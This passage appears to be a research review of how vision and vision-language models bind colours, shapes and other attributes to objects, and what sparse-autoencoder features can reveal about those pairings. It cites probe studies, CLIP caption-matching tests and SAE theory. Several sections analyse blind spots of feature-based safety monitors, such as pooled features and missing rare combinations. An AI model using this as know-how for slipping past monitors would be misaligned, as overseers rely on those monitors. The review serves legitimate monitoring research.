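The subtraction is valid because the object code determines the feature code. With the subtraction, the list of attributes in the example scores zero out of a possible third of a bit. The definition depends on which attributes the researcher includes. "Holding a knife" could be an attribute of the child, but the experiments use simpler attributes such as colours, shapes and materials.

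Nobody can compute $H(O \mid Z)$ directly for a large model, so Huang and colleagues estimate it from probe errors. They train a probe for each object type in turn, give it the correct answers for the earlier types, and add up the losses. On average, the sum can't be lower than the true uncertainty, so a weak object probe makes the model seem to carry less information about the objects than it does. In the conditioned version, a weak feature probe has the opposite effect, because the researchers then subtract too little feature information.

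### The summary token against the patch tokens

Huang and colleagues' main test, ColorShape, uses pictures made from eight colours and eight shapes. Each picture uses six of the colours and six of the shapes, each at least once, and shows 18 of their 36 possible combinations, placed at random without overlap. The test pictures use sets of colours and shapes that didn't occur in training, so the probes can't succeed by memorising them. The object code has 39.9 bits of uncertainty and the feature code has 7.0, which leaves 32.9 bits that only binding information can resolve.

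The model was DINOv2's large version, and the probes recovered these amounts on the test pictures:

| Input | Probe | Conditional binding information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

The linear figure depends on which feature information is subtracted. In all three rows for the summary token, Huang and colleagues subtract the feature information that the quadratic probe recovered. Subtracting only what the linear probe recovered about features gives a linear result of about 3 bits, or 9%, which is still small. A linear readout of the summary token recovers many of the attributes in these crowded pictures but very little about how they combine.

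The deep network has about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe and does only slightly better. Huang and colleagues infer that most of the binding information in the summary token is quadratic, provided that the deep network found nearly all there is. They then built a more restricted quadratic probe with one matrix per colour and one per shape. If $z$ is the token's vector, leaving aside the earlier answers that the probe also receives, the score for a red square is essentially

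$$(U_{\text{red}}\,z)^\top (V_{\text{square}}\,z) + b,$$

and the red circle uses the same $U_{\text{red}}$. This version has a sixth of the parameters and loses only 2.4 bits. The summary token thus seems to hold colour and shape in parts that a reader has to multiply to learn which combinations are present, whereas an SAE's encoder takes a weighted sum and cuts it off at zero.

For each object type, such as "red square", the attention probe learns to give every patch token a weight, then applies a quadratic readout to the weighted average of the tokens. When the picture contained the object, the highest weight almost always fell on one of that object's patches.

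The patch tokens contain nearly all the binding information in these pictures, and the summary token contains less than half. The patch tokens may contain so much partly because the objects don't overlap, so a token that describes its own square and its immediate surroundings already has the right colour together with the right shape. The model doesn't have to connect distant patches, so the result provides little evidence about large objects, where the same-object signal is weakest.

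Huang and colleagues also prove that binding information can't increase from one layer to the next. This limit applies to all of a layer's tokens together, so the summary token may still gain information from the patches. The limit also applies to any sparse code computed from those tokens.

### Occlusion and real photographs

For more varied pictures, Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average of all the patch tokens. The results below therefore apply to pooled representations, and none of them corresponds to the 94.1% from separate patch tokens.

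One test of occlusion used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple solids on a plain surface. Lowering the camera makes the solids hide one another. The share of conditional binding information in DINOv2 fell steadily from 58.7% with the highest camera to 45.0% with the lowest. Singal found no effect of occlusion on the same-object probe after matching objects for size. The two findings are compatible, because the visible patches of a half-hidden cube may still group well while a pooled vector no longer links the cube to its colour. A low camera also changes the perspective and the apparent sizes, so occlusion may not explain the whole drop.

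CLIP's share also fell as the vocabulary of the ColorShape pictures grew from one to seven colours and shapes, although far more slowly than the number of possible scenes increased.

For real photographs, the team used about 50,000 images from Visual Genome, which has labels for objects and their attributes. They paired the 20 most common object classes with either 20 colours or the 20 most common attributes. DINOv2 scored 41.8% on colours and 47.0% on general attributes. CLIP scored 45.8% on colours and 39.9% on general attributes with images 224 pixels wide, and 46.4% and 45.6% with images 336 pixels wide. These scores are close to those for a seven-colour ColorShape set, where DINOv2 also scored 41.8%.

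The figures for photographs are rougher than those for synthetic images. Nobody controls how often a white car and a grey road appear together in photographs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty as if each object occurred independently. Real scenes are more predictable than that, which probably makes the shares too high. The labels are also incomplete, and the researchers treated a missing attribute as a separate value.

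### Decodable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that binding information can be extracted from the model, but the model's own later stages may never extract it. Huang and colleagues point out this limitation of their own measurements.

CLIP's image vectors clearly carry information about which attributes belong to which object, even though CLIP often fails to match those attributes to captions. It matches pictures to captions by comparing one image vector with one text vector. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested it on scenes with two objects, where it had to choose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped. For a red cube and a blue sphere, the wrong caption would be "blue cube and red sphere". CLIP chose correctly 58% of the time on CLEVR test scenes and 50% on a set with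 rendered animals, where guessing gives 50% on both. Yet linear probes on the same image vectors identified the colour of a given object with 96% accuracy on CLEVR, and did about as well on the animals' attributes.

The official chance level for those probes is 12%, one in eight colours, but that is too low a baseline, because guessing between the two colours in the picture would be right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues provide a better one. They trained an encoder to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and it reached 66%. The evidence of binding is the gap between that 66% and the probes' 96%. Koishigarina and colleagues also found that multiplying the text vectors by one learned matrix, with CLIP itself unchanged, raised caption matching on CLEVR to 95%. This shows that the image vectors already contained the pairings, although CLIP's usual comparison with the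 text did not recover them.

A linear probe does well on this task but fails almost completely on ColorShape. The tasks differ in several ways, including the model used, but the main difference is probably the number of objects. The accuracy of Koishigarina and colleagues' own probes fell to around 60% as they added objects, so results from pictures with two objects don't carry over to crowded scenes.

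In models that produce text, researchers can test whether the model uses the information it carries by swapping internal states. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of pictures such as a normal ostrich and an edited one with three legs. A small Qwen2.5-VL model counted correctly on 138 of the 197 normal pictures and on 6 of the edited ones. In about half of the edited pictures where it gave the familiar number, a probe still found the true count at some middle layer. Zhou and colleagues then ran the model on the normal picture and replaced the state of the last prompt token with the one from the edited picture. This hardly moved the answer towards the edited count when done in the early and middle layers, but had a clear effect from layer 27 of 36. Because they replaced only that one token, image tokens in the middle layers may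 still affect the answer.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) reports something similar for three models answering yes/no questions about whether an object is present. In 68% to 91% of the errors, some middle layer favoured the correct answer, but replacing states at those layers almost never corrected the final answer. When the models wrongly answered "no", the middle layers nearly always favoured "yes", but when the models wrongly answered "yes", the middle layers hardly ever favoured "no". A layer that favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed would produce the same pattern, so the first result is weak evidence that the middle layers encoded the correct answer.

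There is also evidence that models use some grouping information. In DINOv2's middle layers, Li and colleagues found that patches attend somewhat more to patches with high same-object scores, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.20. Sabri and colleagues edited a single attention head in 215 photographs with several people. They gave a patch on person A the part of the query that determines where the head attends, taken from a patch on person B. On average, the head switched from attending more to A to attending more to B, and random edits of the same size had almost no effect. Two later heads that also distinguish individuals shifted slightly towards B but still attended more to A, so the model apparently had other ways of tracking which person the patch belonged to.

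## How vision-language models use binding information and where they fail

To answer a question about the colour of the square in a picture, a vision-language model has to find the square among its image tokens and then retrieve the square's colour, not another object's. Researchers have worked out parts of this process in some detail, starting with text-only models.

### Binding identifiers in language models

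Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short texts about who lives where. One text put Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to say which city Bob lives in. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same tag, which they called a binding ID. "Bob" and "Thailand" share one tag, "Alice" and "France" share another, and the model answers by looking for the country with Bob's tag. The tags are vectors that the model adds to the content:

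$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $e$ is an entity such as Bob, $a$ is an attribute such as Thailand, and $k$ is the number of the pair. The $f$ terms represent the content, and the $b$ terms are the binding ID, which does not depend on the content.

If these sums are right, an experimenter can swap the tags without changing the names or countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags from 500 samples, then added it to one country's activations and subtracted it from the other's. Before the swap, Meta's open model LLaMA-30B answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. Afterward it answered at most 3% correctly, because it gave each person the other person's city. Swapping the names' tags as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect. Accuracy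 also depended on the distance between the tags. It fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two people, when Feng and Steinhardt moved one tag close to the other.

Models also use mechanisms other than binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different one. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, reports that models combine three ways of retrieving a bound item. One uses the item's place in the order of the text. It works well for items near the beginning or end but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the other two give sharper signals.

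### Looking objects up by position

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found a similar scheme in Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. They showed it a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the last. The model's tag for an object turned out to be the object's position in the picture. The process has three stages:

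1. At the caption words for each object already described, attention heads in layers 15 to 17 match the words to the object's image patches and retrieve its position.
2. At the last word of the prompt, heads in layers 18 to 21 use those positions to work out where the remaining object is.
3. Heads in layers 21 to 27 attend to the patches at that position and retrieve the colour and shape.

Models seem to answer a direct question about the colour of the square in much the same way, using the word "square" to find a position and then the position to find a colour.

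Assouel and colleagues tested the second stage with a picture of two objects and a copy with the objects swapped. They ran the model on both and transferred the output of single heads from the copy to the original, at the last word only. The target object was the same in both pictures, so transferring a head that carried its colour should have made no difference. Transferring the heads in layers 18 to 21 made the model favour the other object's colour, so these heads carry a location.

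For the third stage, they edited the image tokens' keys. In attention, a token's key determines which other tokens find it, and its value is what they retrieve from it. With $K_A$ and $K_B$ as the keys of the patches at positions A and B, the edit was

$$D_{A\to B} = \mathbb{E}\,[K_B - K_A], \qquad K_A' = K_A + D_{A\to B}, \qquad K_B' = K_B - D_{A\to B},$$

with the average taken over many pictures. When they made this edit in layers 21 to 28, the model named the colour at the other position in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of positions. The same edit in earlier layers, or in all layers at once, worked far less well. Only the keys changed, so the model was retrieving a real colour from the wrong place.

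Some ordinary errors come from the same mechanism. The signal for position was weaker when many objects shared colours and shapes, and the model then made more mistakes. Assouel and colleagues took the state of the last token at layer 18 and replaced it with an average state from easier pictures that had their target in the same place:

| Grid | Few shared attributes | Many shared attributes | Many shared, state replaced |
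|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4×4 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement gave the model the correct location and recovered about half of the lost accuracy. About half of the extra errors must therefore arise by layer 18, while the model is computing that location. The rest probably arise during retrieval.

All of this comes from one model and neat grids in which every object covered four patches. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the main signal for the order of objects to the vision encoder and a weaker one to the language model, and reports that amplifying these signals corrected binding failures in natural images. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) gives evidence that some models also encode the pairing of attribute and object in their text tokens. Probes recover an object's colour from the word for its shape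 more easily in models trained on images than in their text-only counterparts.

### Objects that share attributes

The trouble with shared attributes had shown up earlier in the models' answers. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave Treisman's search tasks to GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all now several generations old. The models never missed a green circle among red ones, with up to 50 distractors, but that task requires knowing only that there is some green in the picture. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as the number of objects grew.

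Campbell and colleagues then asked the models to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects and counted the "feature triplets" in each scene. A feature triplet is three objects in which one pair shares an attribute and another pair shares a different attribute. For example, in a triplet of a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a model may mix up the features and report a yellow X, much as people do in illusory conjunctions. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets and in scenes with more objects.

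This is weaker evidence of misbinding than it seems, because the error score counted every edit needed to correct the description, including adding objects the model had left out. The same models were worst at counting objects when all of them had the same colour and shape, where no wrong pairing is possible. Similar objects therefore seem to cause a more general difficulty in keeping track of which object is which, with pairing errors as one result. Weak position tags would explain both the counting errors and the pairing errors.

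Campbell and colleagues argue that a model with a separate code for every combination, one for "green X" and another for "green triangle", would have no separate attributes to mix up. Errors when objects share an attribute therefore suggest that the model builds its code for an object out of reusable parts. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-VL in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. They used pictures of a single letter, with four letter shapes and four colours. For each of the 16 combinations, they averaged the patch vectors over 81 positions, then measured how similar the averages were. If codes consist of reusable parts, a green L should be somewhat similar to a green T and to a red L. If every combination has its own code, a green L should be similar only to itself. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the reusable-parts pattern and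 0.63 with the separate-codes pattern.

The 0.63 does not support separate codes, even partially. If the first pattern assigns a similarity of one half to letters that share one attribute, the two ideal patterns correlate with each other at 0.63, so a model with no combination codes would get the same score. LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 also fitted the reusable-parts pattern better, although Gemma's fit was looser (0.62 against 0.46).

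To see whether the overlap causes interference, Haputhanthri and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL scenes of 50 letters with one target. A third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. The model attended mostly to distractors that shared an attribute with the target. They interpret this as interference, but a sensible search for a green T would also check green letters and Ts first. The attention pattern shows where the model could go wrong, but showing that it causes the errors would require intervening on that attention.

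### Pointing at one object at a time

People avoid these errors by attending to objects one after another. Some vision-language models can do something similar by pointing, which means writing each object's coordinates before answering. Molmo, an open model, learned to do this in training. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that while Molmo writes an object's coordinates, its attention in layer 19 centres on that object, although its training didn't specify where to attend. When they replaced the attention for one object with that for another, the model became more likely to write the other object's coordinates. The model also tracked its progress. When they sent it back to an object it had already counted, it didn't start again from there.

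They then trained Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 search scenes, either to answer directly or to point to each letter first by giving its position, shape and colour. Both versions became nearly perfect on scenes with one target, but only the pointing version stayed accurate on scenes with more targets, which should be easier. The gap was larger in counting. After training on scenes with up to ten objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on larger counts, while the pointing version still did well.

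Pointing also makes the answer longer, which gives the model more computation. But models did worse when they wrote dots instead of coordinates, or gave the coordinates after the description, so giving the location first seems to matter. The paper's conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors is too strong. A direct-answer model that fails on new counts has learned a shortcut, which needn't involve binding errors. The training answers also came from a program that knew where every object was. On real photographs, the pointing and direct-answer models both struggled, even with counts in the range they had trained on.

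### Is CLIP a bag of words?

CLIP supplies the image encoder for many vision-language models. In 2023 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that it often behaves like a bag of words, registering "orange", "blue", "square" and "triangle" but not which colour goes with which shape. This may be because CLIP is trained to match each picture with its own caption. The right words are usually enough to pick out that caption, so the training barely rewards getting the pairs right.

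Koishigarina and colleagues add to their probe evidence that CLIP's image vectors contain the pairings with a search experiment. Each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own caption matching stayed at chance. Exact counts of each attribute would in principle be enough for this task, because red objects outnumber cubes by one only when the red sphere is present. But a single vector is unlikely to hold counts that precise for 35 objects, so the result probably reflects binding.

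Their repair, a learned matrix applied to the text vectors, also helps on photographs. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of captions with subtle mistakes, it raised CLIP's accuracy on swapped captions from 62% to 74%. Retraining all 151 million of CLIP's parameters on such captions gave 75%. The matrix has only 262,000 parameters, so most of what retraining achieves was already available in CLIP's vectors. Still, both methods got about a quarter of the swapped captions wrong. CLIP compares images with text roughly as if each were a "bag of words", but its image vectors do contain information about which attributes belong to which objects, at least for scenes with few objects.

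Models such as LLaVA use CLIP's patch tokens but not its caption matching, so CLIP's score on swapped captions is weak evidence of how well these models will bind attributes to objects.

### What training on near misses repairs

A common remedy is to train on hard negatives, wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. *Auto-Comp* (2026) found that training models that match images with captions on swapped captions helped them with swapped captions, but barely helped when several objects in the scene had the same attribute. A model can therefore pass a swap test and still fail in the scenes where binding is hardest.

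Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, asked the same of models that generate text: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2. Each training question came with the right answer and two hard negatives, and the loss pushed the model to score the right answer higher. (A first version of the loss was computed almost entirely over the placeholder tokens that stand for the image, and it made both LLaVA models worse. The results here are for the corrected version.)

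The clearest improvement was in spatial relations. On CV-Bench, an independent benchmark, accuracy on questions about the relative position of two objects rose from 57.6% to 60.8% for LLaVA-1.5, from 62.8% to 85.9% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 63.8% to 69.8% for Idefics2. Most of the gain required spatial questions in the training set. Part of it came from more than learning the answer words, since LLaVA-NeXT still got about two thirds of the usual gain on "above" and "below" when it trained only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right".

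There was little sign of better attribute binding. The training benchmark includes colour questions in which one wrong option is the colour of another object in the picture, and LLaVA-1.5's score on these fell from 73.3% to 72.4%. LLaVA-NeXT improved mostly on spatial and counting questions, and Idefics2 didn't improve on the benchmark overall. The hard negatives may also have contributed little. LLaVA-1.5 scored 48.5% overall with no training, 51.3% when trained on the right answers alone, and 51.5% with the full method.

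Chodavarapu also repeated the tests with a plain grey image. LLaVA-1.5 improved by 5.4 points with the grey image and by only 2.6 with the real one, so it had mostly learned to guess better from the wording. Questions about parts and wholes were almost useless as a test of vision, because six models answered 66% to 95% of a larger set correctly without seeing the pictures. For example, a model can reject "the pants are wearing the man" from the wording alone. A test built from knives and toys could have the same problem, since a model could guess that the adult has the knife. The test needs to include both versions of each swap pair, and a model that ignores the picture should then score no better than chance.

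### How common the errors are now

*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent misbinding rates. Its benchmark has 524 images, nearly all photographs of three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars. It asks 9,580 questions about which object has which colour, and counts a wrong answer as a misbinding when it matches another object in the group. In August 2026, misbindings made up 5.8% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's answers, 9.3% of Qwen3-VL-Plus's, and between 14% and 34% for five smaller open models.

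About 80% of the misbindings involved an object right next to the target, compared with roughly 60% expected by chance for the benchmark's mix of group sizes. The chance rate is high because most groups have only three objects, and in a row of $n$ objects, a wrong object chosen at random is a neighbour $2/n$ of the time.

The rates for the two strongest models may also be too high, because this benchmark can't fully separate misbinding from plain misperception, the way Prinzmetal's experiments did. If a model mistakes a dark blue car for black and there happens to be a black car in the row, the error is counted as a misbinding. Xu and colleagues also asked about close crops of the target, which removed most of the competing objects. LLaVA-1.5's rate fell from 34% to 15%, as one would expect if the neighbours were causing the errors. Gemini's rose from 7.2% to 9.0%, and Qwen3-VL-Plus's from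 8.9% to 10.0%. Cropping may have confused these models in other ways, but many of their counted misbindings evidently don't depend on having the neighbour in view.

Asking a model to list the objects with their colours before answering is similar to pointing but easier to do. It cut InternVL3's misbinding rate from 14.0% to 9.7%, but lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by more than 22 points.

These pictures are not strict swap pairs, and nobody seems to have published comparable rates for the strongest models released since. A reasonable estimate is that good models in mid-2026 err on a few percent of questions about the colours of similar objects in a clear photograph. Error rates could be considerably higher for crowded scenes and for questions about who is holding what.

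### Model errors and monitor errors

A low error rate in the model doesn't carry over to a monitor that reads the model's features. Suppose the picture shows the adult with the knife and the child with the toy, and the monitor should raise a flag only if the child has the knife. There are four possible outcomes:

| Knife-holder according to the model | Knife-holder according to the monitor | Outcome |
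|---|---|---|
| Adult | Adult | No flag, correctly |
| Adult | Child | False alarm caused by the monitor |
| Child | Child | False alarm caused by the model, which the monitor read correctly |
| Child | Adult | No flag, but only because two errors cancelled out |

The third outcome is a false alarm for a filter that screens pictures, but the flag is useful for a monitor that watches a household robot. A robot that misidentifies the child as holding a knife may act on that error.

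Scoring the monitor only against the true content of the pictures doesn't separate these cases. It would be better to also ask the model who is holding the knife in both pictures of each swap pair, and to score the monitor separately on the pairs the model gets right. A monitor whose pooled features are the same for both pictures will still get only half of the pictures right, even if the model improves.

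A model may answer correctly even when the monitor could not have read the pairing of object and attribute. Qwen2-VL combines the colour with the question only in layers 21 to 27, at the last token of the prompt. In the image tokens, the link between an object and its colour depends largely on a position tag, which is the same for any object in that place. Someone who names features by the images that activate them most would probably see no common theme in that tag and leave it out of the monitor.

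## What a sparse code can say about which attributes go together

An SAE processes one vector at a time, so its code can distinguish the two scenes of a swap pair only if the SAE receives different vectors for them. A small example shows when the vectors differ and what kind of feature reveals the difference.

### Four attributes and two objects

Let $r$, $b$, $s$ and $c$ be the directions for red, blue, square and circle, each with length 1 and at right angles to the other three. An object's vector is the sum of its attributes, so a red square is $r+s$. If a model adds up all the objects in a scene, a red square with a blue circle and a blue square with a red circle come out as

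$$(r+s)+(b+c) \;=\; r+b+s+c \;=\; (b+s)+(r+c).$$

The two scenes have the same vector, so a deeper probe or a larger dictionary can't separate them. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector gives the same result whichever animal is sitting on the other. Huang and colleagues recovered some of the pairings from real summary tokens, so those tokens can't be plain sums of this kind.

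Now suppose the model keeps one vector per object, as patch tokens roughly do when objects don't overlap. A "red square" feature can add the two attributes and apply a threshold:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(r^\top x + s^\top x - 1.5).$$

| Object | Red | Square | "Red square" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

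The highest activation is 0.5 in the first scene and 0 in the second, so this conjunctive feature still distinguishes the scenes after maximum pooling, unlike individual "red" and "square" features. The difference comes from the threshold, without which the scores add up to 2 in both scenes (2 + 0 in one, 1 + 1 in the other). The model also has to apply the threshold before it combines the objects, because on the summed vector the feature equals 0.5 for both scenes.

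Separate features are enough for a monitor that reads each object's code, because "red" and "square" are active on the same object only in the first scene. Pooling makes conjunctive features necessary, but they are a rough substitute for a true AND. An object that is twice as red as usual and not square scores $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, the same as an ordinary red square, whereas multiplying the two attributes would give 0.

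The sums are equal only if both objects have the same weight. If the square is larger and has twice the weight, the first scene becomes $2(r+s)+(b+c)$ and the second $2(b+s)+(r+c)$. Red has strength 2 in the first scene and 1 in the second, so matching strengths indicate which attributes belong together. A monitor that records only whether each feature is on or off loses this information.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* found a code of this kind in a toy transformer that copies two items in order. The transformer has no separate feature for order, but represents it by the relative strengths of other features. In one SAE trained on it, a single feature's activation had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. Rescaling that feature swapped the two items in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8%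 of those where it was active. So an SAE can preserve a relation in the size of an activation. In photographs, activation strengths also vary with size, lighting and how typical an object is, so two attributes could match in strength by accident.

### The cost of a feature for every combination

The number of possible conjunctive features is the product of the number of values each attribute can take. The ColorShape pictures have eight colours and eight shapes, which need 16 features if represented separately but 64 if each combination has its own. According to Wattenberg and Viégas, $m$ concepts produce up to $m^2$ pair features in one family of binding schemes. The CLIP dictionary that Stevens and colleagues trained has 24,576 features, enough for every ordered pair drawn from 156 concepts or every ordered triple drawn from 29. Even the 34 million features of Anthropic's largest dictionary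 for Claude 3 Sonnet would cover the pairs of only about 5,800 concepts.

A dictionary doesn't need a feature for every combination, because most never occur, but it can miss combinations that are possible but rare. Suppose one picture in 20 contains a child and one in 500 contains a knife. If the two are independent, one picture in 10,000 contains both, and in most of those the child won't be holding the knife. An SAE lowers its training loss mainly by learning features for common patterns, so it may well learn none for a child holding a knife. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each concept may be common enough for a feature while the pair is too rare. They call such missing features "dark matter". This is a problem for safety monitors because the combinations they have to catch are usually rare.

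Dictionaries do contain features for combinations of attributes, though not necessarily the combinations a designer would choose. Wattenberg and Viégas cite an early language-model dictionary from Anthropic that had no general feature for English prepositions, but had separate features for those in scientific writing and those in discussions of poetry.

### Why training can favour combinations anyway

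Still, the training loss can be lower when an SAE learns combinations. If a red square is represented as $r+s$, separate features for red and square each have activation 1, and the sparsity penalty counts their sum, 2. A single "red square" feature of length 1 points along $(r+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$. Both versions reconstruct the vector exactly, but the penalty is 29% lower for the combined feature. In a TopK SAE, the combined feature uses one of the $k$ places instead of two.

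*Tree SAE* (2026) describes this as a general problem: a combined feature can give the same reconstruction with fewer active features, which stops the SAE from learning the basic concepts. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a "red triangle" feature that forms when colour and shape often occur together. Both treat such features as a defect, since a "red triangle" feature makes it harder to see how the model uses redness. The same feature is useful for a monitor that has to detect which colour goes with which shape.

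The original toy experiment on this is *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Demian Till had argued that the sparsity penalty could make SAEs learn common combinations of features, and the researchers tested this on data whose true features they knew. Each example had one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes". A small network compressed the four attributes into two dimensions, placing the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on these two-dimensional activations, with many learning rates and sparsity penalties.

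When the colour and shape in an example always had the same strength, the SAEs mostly learned combinations, and only one of the five runs shown in detail found any of the original attributes. When the strengths varied independently, nearly all the SAEs learned clean colour-shape pairs. Adding a penalty for features that point in similar directions didn't help.

Commenters objected that the first dataset made this almost inevitable. If colour and shape always have equal strength, the data consists of four diagonal lines, and the diagonals describe it better than the axes do. One of the researchers agreed that the "true" features in that dataset weren't the ones they had intended.

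The penalty can also explain the second result. Let $u$ and $v$ be the strengths of colour and shape, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. For exact reconstruction, the penalty is $u+v$ with separate features and $\sqrt{2}\max(u,v)$ with combined ones. These average 1 and about 0.94, so the penalty is slightly lower with combined features. The toy data also does not show their main disadvantage, which is that they usually need a larger dictionary. Two colours and two shapes make four attributes and four combinations, so here the two dictionaries are the same size.

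In a third version, three quarters of the examples contained a lone colour or a lone shape. A lone attribute of strength $u$ adds $u$ to the loss if it has its own feature, but $\sqrt{2}\,u$ if two combined features represent it. By the same calculation, separate features have the lower loss when more than about 22% of examples contain a lone attribute. At 75%, their average loss is 0.63, against 0.77 for combined features. The SAEs found the separate attributes more often in this version, but not reliably, so the loss can't fully explain the results. Some runs must have got stuck at worse solutions. Till had noticed the same in the first experiment, where many SAEs didn't find the solution with the lowest training loss.

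### The pull towards separate attributes

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a well-trained dictionary tends towards basic concepts. Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The new word saves a word on most days, but describing a tree on its own then takes something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is no shorter than two ordinary words. They prove that if a sparse set of basic features exists and occurs in enough different combinations, a smaller dictionary that describes everything exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They also prove that limited dictionaries recover the most common basic features first, under suitable conditions.

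Their tests used text embeddings, where one vector represents a whole text. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. This stability fits the theory, although a common combination of basic features could also be stable. The proofs hold only if the basic features occur apart from each other. If every knife in the training pictures were grey, no method could separate "knife" from "grey knife".

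Very large dictionaries may instead give each combination of attributes its own feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that as a dictionary with a sparsity penalty gets wider, its categories become finer, until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. Red squares and red circles would then share no features. The proof needs a dictionary far larger than anyone trains, about half a million features for 1,000 data points. Dorrell also finds that separate features are stable when the others can still take their full range of values with one switched off. This is roughly true of colour and shape if every colour occurs with every shape.

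Patch tokens probably produce a mixture of single-attribute and combined features. A patch of red wall has a colour but no particular shape, which favours a plain "red" feature. Ripe strawberries always have much the same colour, texture and shape, which favours a single feature for all three. Features for separate attributes are easier to name and more likely to cover unusual pictures, but when a monitor pools them across patches, it loses the information about which attributes belong to the same object.

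### When attributes don't simply add up

Even for a single object, the code for a combination may differ from the combined codes for its parts. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add features to the code for "shovel" without removing any. That held for sufficiently wide SAEs in a toy model. In language models, they put up to five adjectives in front of each of 200 nouns and compared the SAE features active on the noun itself. Typically, 20% to 60% of the plain noun's active features switched off, and more switched off as they added adjectives.

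Most of these features had not met strong opposition. Among the lost features that had been active earlier in the network, about 80% had fallen to around their threshold on the noun, and few were clearly negative. A more specific feature may have taken over in some cases, but SAEs designed to reduce such takeovers lost features in much the same way. Some of the loss may also come from having any extra word before the noun, whatever it means. (A TopK SAE can't pass this test in principle, because a new active feature has to displace an old one.)

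If vision SAEs behave similarly, a rule like "child AND knife" may fail even without a binding error. A designer who picks the "knife" feature from pictures of knives on kitchen counters can't assume that it stays active on a knife in a child's hand.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, trace part of the difficulty to the decoder. Because an ordinary decoder only adds directions, it has to represent "Starbucks" either with a dedicated feature or as "star" plus "coffee", which is also how it would represent a text that happens to mention both. Their version adds products of activations:

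$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + A z + \lambda_2\, B(z\otimes z) + \lambda_3\, \Gamma(z\otimes z\otimes z).$$

Here $z$ is the sparse code, $z\otimes z$ lists the products of all pairs of activations, and $z\otimes z\otimes z$ does the same for triples. $A$, $B$ and $\Gamma$ map single features, pairs and triples to directions, and $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ weight the pair and triple terms. The encoder is unchanged. Across four language models, classifiers that used these codes improved by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error. The learned pair weights had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often two features occurred together.

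This helps when a vector describes one object, but it can't by itself separate a swap pair when a vector describes several. If "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" are all active with strength 1, the product of "red" and "square" is 1, and so is the product of "red" and "circle". The decoder therefore gives the same output for both scenes, as any decoder must when it receives the same code. The code itself would have to differ between the scenes, through either a conjunctive feature or unequal strengths.

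### Duplicate features and directions without a label

A model can also preserve pairings by marking each attribute with the object it belongs to. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss a simple scheme in which the model leaves the first object's vector $x$ alone, passes the second object's vector $y$ through a fixed matrix $A$, and adds the results:

$$z = x + A y.$$

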